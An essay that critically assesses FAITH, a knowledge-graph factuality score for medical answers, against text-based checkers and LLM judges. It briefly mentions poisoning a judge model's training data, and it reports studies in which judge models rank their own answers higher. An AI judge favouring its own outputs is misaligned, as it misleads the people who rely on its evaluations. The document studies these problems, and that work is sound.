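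FAITH averages over claims, so a longer answer does not automatically score higher, but an answer's style might raise its score. A model that states textbook facts, such as that a dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis, will often match a direct edge in the graph. One that explains how damaged airways produce the cough may need longer paths and score lower, even if everything it says is true. The trial summaries are some evidence against this, since FAITH and the experts both ranked Alpaca above GPT-4 there.

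Failing to separate two models is also not always a fault, because their explanations may be about equally accurate. This may be true of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini on MedQA, where FActScore did not separate them. Three of the four collections are multiple-choice and have an answer key, so it would be useful to check whether FAITH ranks the models in the same order as their share of correct choices.

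### Rewording an answer

To test stability, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each answer, keeping the medical terms and the relationships between them. They measured how much each score varied across the paraphrases with the *coefficient of variation*:

CV = standard deviation / mean

FAITH's average was 0.014 and BLEU-4's was 0.910, which is 65 times as high.

Dividing by the mean exaggerates the difference. BLEU-4 is often close to zero for a reworded answer, and a small mean makes the coefficient large. If BLEU-4 had a mean of 0.02 and FAITH a mean of 0.60, the reported coefficients would correspond to standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.008, so BLEU-4 would vary only about twice as much in absolute terms.

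The coefficient also changes with the scale. If a raw BERTScore has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.01, its coefficient is 0.011. Rescaling it with a baseline of 0.80 changes the mean to 0.50 and the standard deviation to 0.05, which raises the coefficient to 0.10 even though the ranking of answers stays the same. The coefficient is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. FAITH's scale runs from −1 to 1, so its coefficient would become very large for answers that scored near zero. A better test would compare the variation among paraphrases of one answer with the variation among different answers. A score is precise enough if rewording changes it much less than a real difference in content does.

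BLEU-4 depends heavily on wording, as the warfarin example showed, so FAITH's advantage is real even if the ratio overstates it. But the paraphrases kept exactly the content FAITH uses, so the test mostly shows that GPT-4o extracts similar claims from similar texts. That consistency is still useful to confirm, because two runs of VeriScore on the *same* text produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. A harder test would replace the medical terms with a patient's words, such as "coughing up blood" for haemoptysis.

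A good score should also change when the meaning does. Replacing "contraindicated" with "indicated" is a small edit that should lower the score sharply, but the paraphrase test contains no such edits. A stable score can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language models as judges and found that those with highly repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

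### Finding the wrong claim

Zhou and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they gave less than full marks for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of cases, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest.

The 83.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims FAITH scored per answer, which the main text does not report. If an answer has *n* scored claims, a random ranking puts the marked one among the lowest five with a probability of 5/*n*, or with certainty if *n* is five or less:

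| Scored claims per answer | Chance of ranking the marked claim lowest | Chance of ranking it among the lowest five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 17% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 30 | 3% | 17% |

With six claims per answer, FAITH's result of 83.6% would be no better than chance. Other studies suggest the answers probably contained more. In *NewsBench* (2026), Wilde, Fisher and colleagues tested four models on questions about politics and current events, and counted 11 to 19 checkable claims per answer, depending on the model. In the biographies and general answers that Amatya and colleagues scored, the models that wrote at length averaged 23 to 33. With 11 to 33 claims per answer, chance would give between about 15% and 45%, and FAITH's result would be good. But explanations of multiple-choice answers may be shorter, and FAITH's count excludes claims that it can't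 match to the graph.

The precision and recall are better evidence. If the recall of 0.59 means that FAITH gave the marked claim its lowest score in 59% of cases, FAITH did well above chance for any answer with more than a few claims. That would also account for much of the 83.6%. With eight claims per answer, a method that ranked the marked claim lowest in 59% of cases, and placed it at random among the other ranks in the rest, would put it among the lowest five in 82% of cases.

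Both figures have wide margins of error. The clinicians' 100 ratings produced at most 100 marked claims, so the 95% interval around 83.6% extends at least 7 percentage points on either side. Zhou and colleagues also note that the choice of the worst claim is partly subjective, since it can depend on the clinician's specialty. Some of FAITH's misses may therefore have been claims that another clinician would have chosen.

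FAITH's lowest-scoring claims can also show what kinds of error a model makes. In GPT-4o's answers, nearly half of the errors in the five most common categories concerned the observable features of diseases, such as their signs and symptoms. Errors about what causes a disease were also common. However, these errors were identified using FAITH's own scores. If GPT-4o mentions symptoms more often than anything else, symptoms will lead the list even if its claims about them are no less accurate. Sparse coverage of a subject in the graph could also move it up the list, because the paths would be longer and the scores lower.

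### A path or a passage

Zhou and colleagues argue that scores based on language models lack sufficient explanation. This is a fair criticism of a model that gives a whole answer a single score, but not of FActScore, which gives a verdict on every claim and can show the passages it retrieved. They tested only FAITH on finding the claims that clinicians rated worst, so it is unclear whether checking against a graph finds these claims better than checking against text.

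A path has the clear advantage of being the actual reason for the score, because FAITH calculates the score directly from it. When a language model reads a passage, its verdict may come from something it learned in training, as when Dammu and colleagues' program accepted the claim about Airbus and Blagnac with irrelevant triples as evidence.

A passage usually gives the reader more information than a path through the knowledge graph. The prescribing information for warfarin includes the exception for pregnant women with mechanical heart valves, and a reader can check who published it and when. A path from warfarin to pregnancy contains only the names of entities and relations. If it runs through a general concept over two or three relations, it may not be useful to a clinician.

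For the false Answer B, "Warfarin is indicated in pregnancy", the path could be more useful than FAITH's score. The formula may give this claim a high score, but anyone who looks at the path will see the edge labelled "contraindicated in" and recognise the mistake. However, readers have little reason to check the path when the score is high.

### Refusing to answer or looking things up

A developer can also use a factuality score to decide which answers need attention. In an experiment on MedQA, Zhou and colleagues selected the GPT-4o answers with the lowest FAITH scores, varying the share from 5% to 50%. They either withheld these answers or had the model try again with information from the medical graph. For comparison, they also selected answers by the model's own uncertainty.

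Using either FAITH or uncertainty as the trigger improved the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers and the FAITH scores of the explanations. FAITH was the better trigger, and this was also true for other models.

The rise in FAITH scores is weak evidence. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.5, and withholding the lowest raises it to 0.6 whether or not the score has anything to do with truth. No other trigger can raise the average FAITH score more by withholding the same number of answers, so uncertainty could not have done better in this comparison. The retrieval results have a similar problem, because the model receives facts from a medical graph and FAITH then checks its answer against a medical graph. This objection applies most to the finding that retrieval particularly improved the factuality of the explanations.

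The rise in accuracy is much better evidence, since the answer key does not depend on FAITH. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a developer withholds 20 answers. If the developer chooses them at random, accuracy stays at about 80%. If the 20 include 10 of the wrong answers, accuracy on the rest rises to 70/80, or 87.5%. The developer also loses 10 correct answers, so whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

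The experiment does not show that the trigger has to be a graph. *LEAF* (Tran, Wang and colleagues) uses a text-based checker for the same purpose in medical question answering. The checker searches medical sources for evidence, and its results guide what the system retrieves for the model. Comparing the two kinds of trigger directly on the same questions would be more informative than the comparison with uncertainty.

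### What the language model still does in FAITH

A judge model may invent facts, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant false information in its training data. FAITH avoids both problems in its last step by using a formula to calculate the verdict. But GPT-4o still extracts the claims that the formula checks, so if it leaves out a dangerous sentence, the graph cannot detect the error.

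One argument for using GPT-4o to extract claims is that extraction is a narrower task than judging truth, and its mistakes are easier to find. Checking an extracted claim against the original sentence doesn't take the medical knowledge needed to spot a wrong verdict. But GPT-4o was also one of the models whose answers FAITH scored. An extractor that silently corrected errors, or handled its own phrasing better than another model's, would favour some models over others. The extractor tests used texts with relations marked by people, so they do not rule out this bias. Repeating the ranking of the five models with a different extractor would test for it directly.

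A program can also extract a claim that the answer mentions but does not make. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a system of cooperating language models. The judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts as a hallucination, even when a model was only reporting another model's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when the researchers scored them in the same way, so a better model would not have fixed it. FAITH could make the same mistake with the sentence "Some websites wrongly say that warfarin is safe in pregnancy" if GPT-4o extracted only "warfarin is safe in pregnancy".

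### How reliable language models are as judges

Recent evidence gives some support to Zhou and colleagues' distrust of language models as judges, especially when they grade whole answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

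All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The first two columns of figures below are derived from the study's results. A rank of 1 is the best.

| Model | Average rank by itself | Average rank by the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
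| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

A benchmark that used only GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge would place that model near the top, while the other judges place it in the middle. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference to this bias (1.26 places), and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

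The study does not show which judges were right, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. The judges also ranked answers by overall clinical judgement, which is a more subjective task than deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

Another experiment suggests that much of the bias comes from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, their preference for their own disappeared. It returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even falsely. If this also holds for medical answers, splitting an answer into short claims should remove much of the bias, in FActScore as much as in FAITH.

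Studies disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places better. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no such bias in any of its 21 models. Both results can be right, since a longer medical answer often contains more useful information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) separated length from content by adding meaningless padding. The bias it measured was smaller in the strongest judges (about 0.13) than in a very small model (0.547), but still present.

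Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different companies. A panel helps only if its judges make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict in about 90% of cases if their errors were independent, but in only 80% if they were always wrong on the same cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families was not enough to make errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt.

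The evidence closest to FActScore comes from checks of single claims. Wilde and colleagues built a fact-checking program from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with web search, and compared it with expert fact-checkers on about 300 claims. Its F1, averaged over true and false claims, was 0.69. It tended to reject claims that the experts accepted, which was also VeriScore's main fault. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the program had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of them, the program was right or the claim was ambiguous. For instance, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

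If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the probability *q*₁ that the judge accepts a correct answer and the probability *q*₀ that it rejects an incorrect one. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all answers, the corrected estimate of the true share is:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

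Suppose that *q*₁ is 0.9, *q*₀ is 0.7, and the judge accepts 78% of the answers. The estimate is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. The researcher needs a sample of human verdicts to measure the two rates, and must measure them separately for each model if a judge is more lenient towards its own model. The correction cannot show which individual verdicts were wrong. FAITH would need a different correction, because its score is not a share of correct claims.

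### What a check costs

Min and colleagues paid $4 for each biography checked by hand. Prices for the automatic scores are hard to find, but the number of steps gives a rough idea of their cost. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists five steps for each claim in the SAFE method, and all but the search itself use a language model. An answer with 20 claims therefore needs at least 80 model calls and 20 searches after SAFE has split it into claims. FActScore's basic version needs about 20 calls for the verdicts. FAITH needs none for its verdicts, although it prompts GPT-4o several times to extract the claims.

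Newer text-based checkers have reduced this advantage. *VeriFastScore* collects the evidence, then uses a small model trained on VeriScore's output to extract and check all the claims in a single call. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the FaStFact system extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim. This saves money but relies more on what the model learned in training, a dependence that graph-based checking is meant to avoid.

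Zhou and colleagues also suggest that using FAITH to decide when to retrieve information could cost less than retrieving it for every question. That depends on the cost of running FAITH, which has to extract and score the claims in every answer before it can select any for retrieval. Retrieving information for every question could well be cheaper, unless the developer needs the factuality scores anyway.
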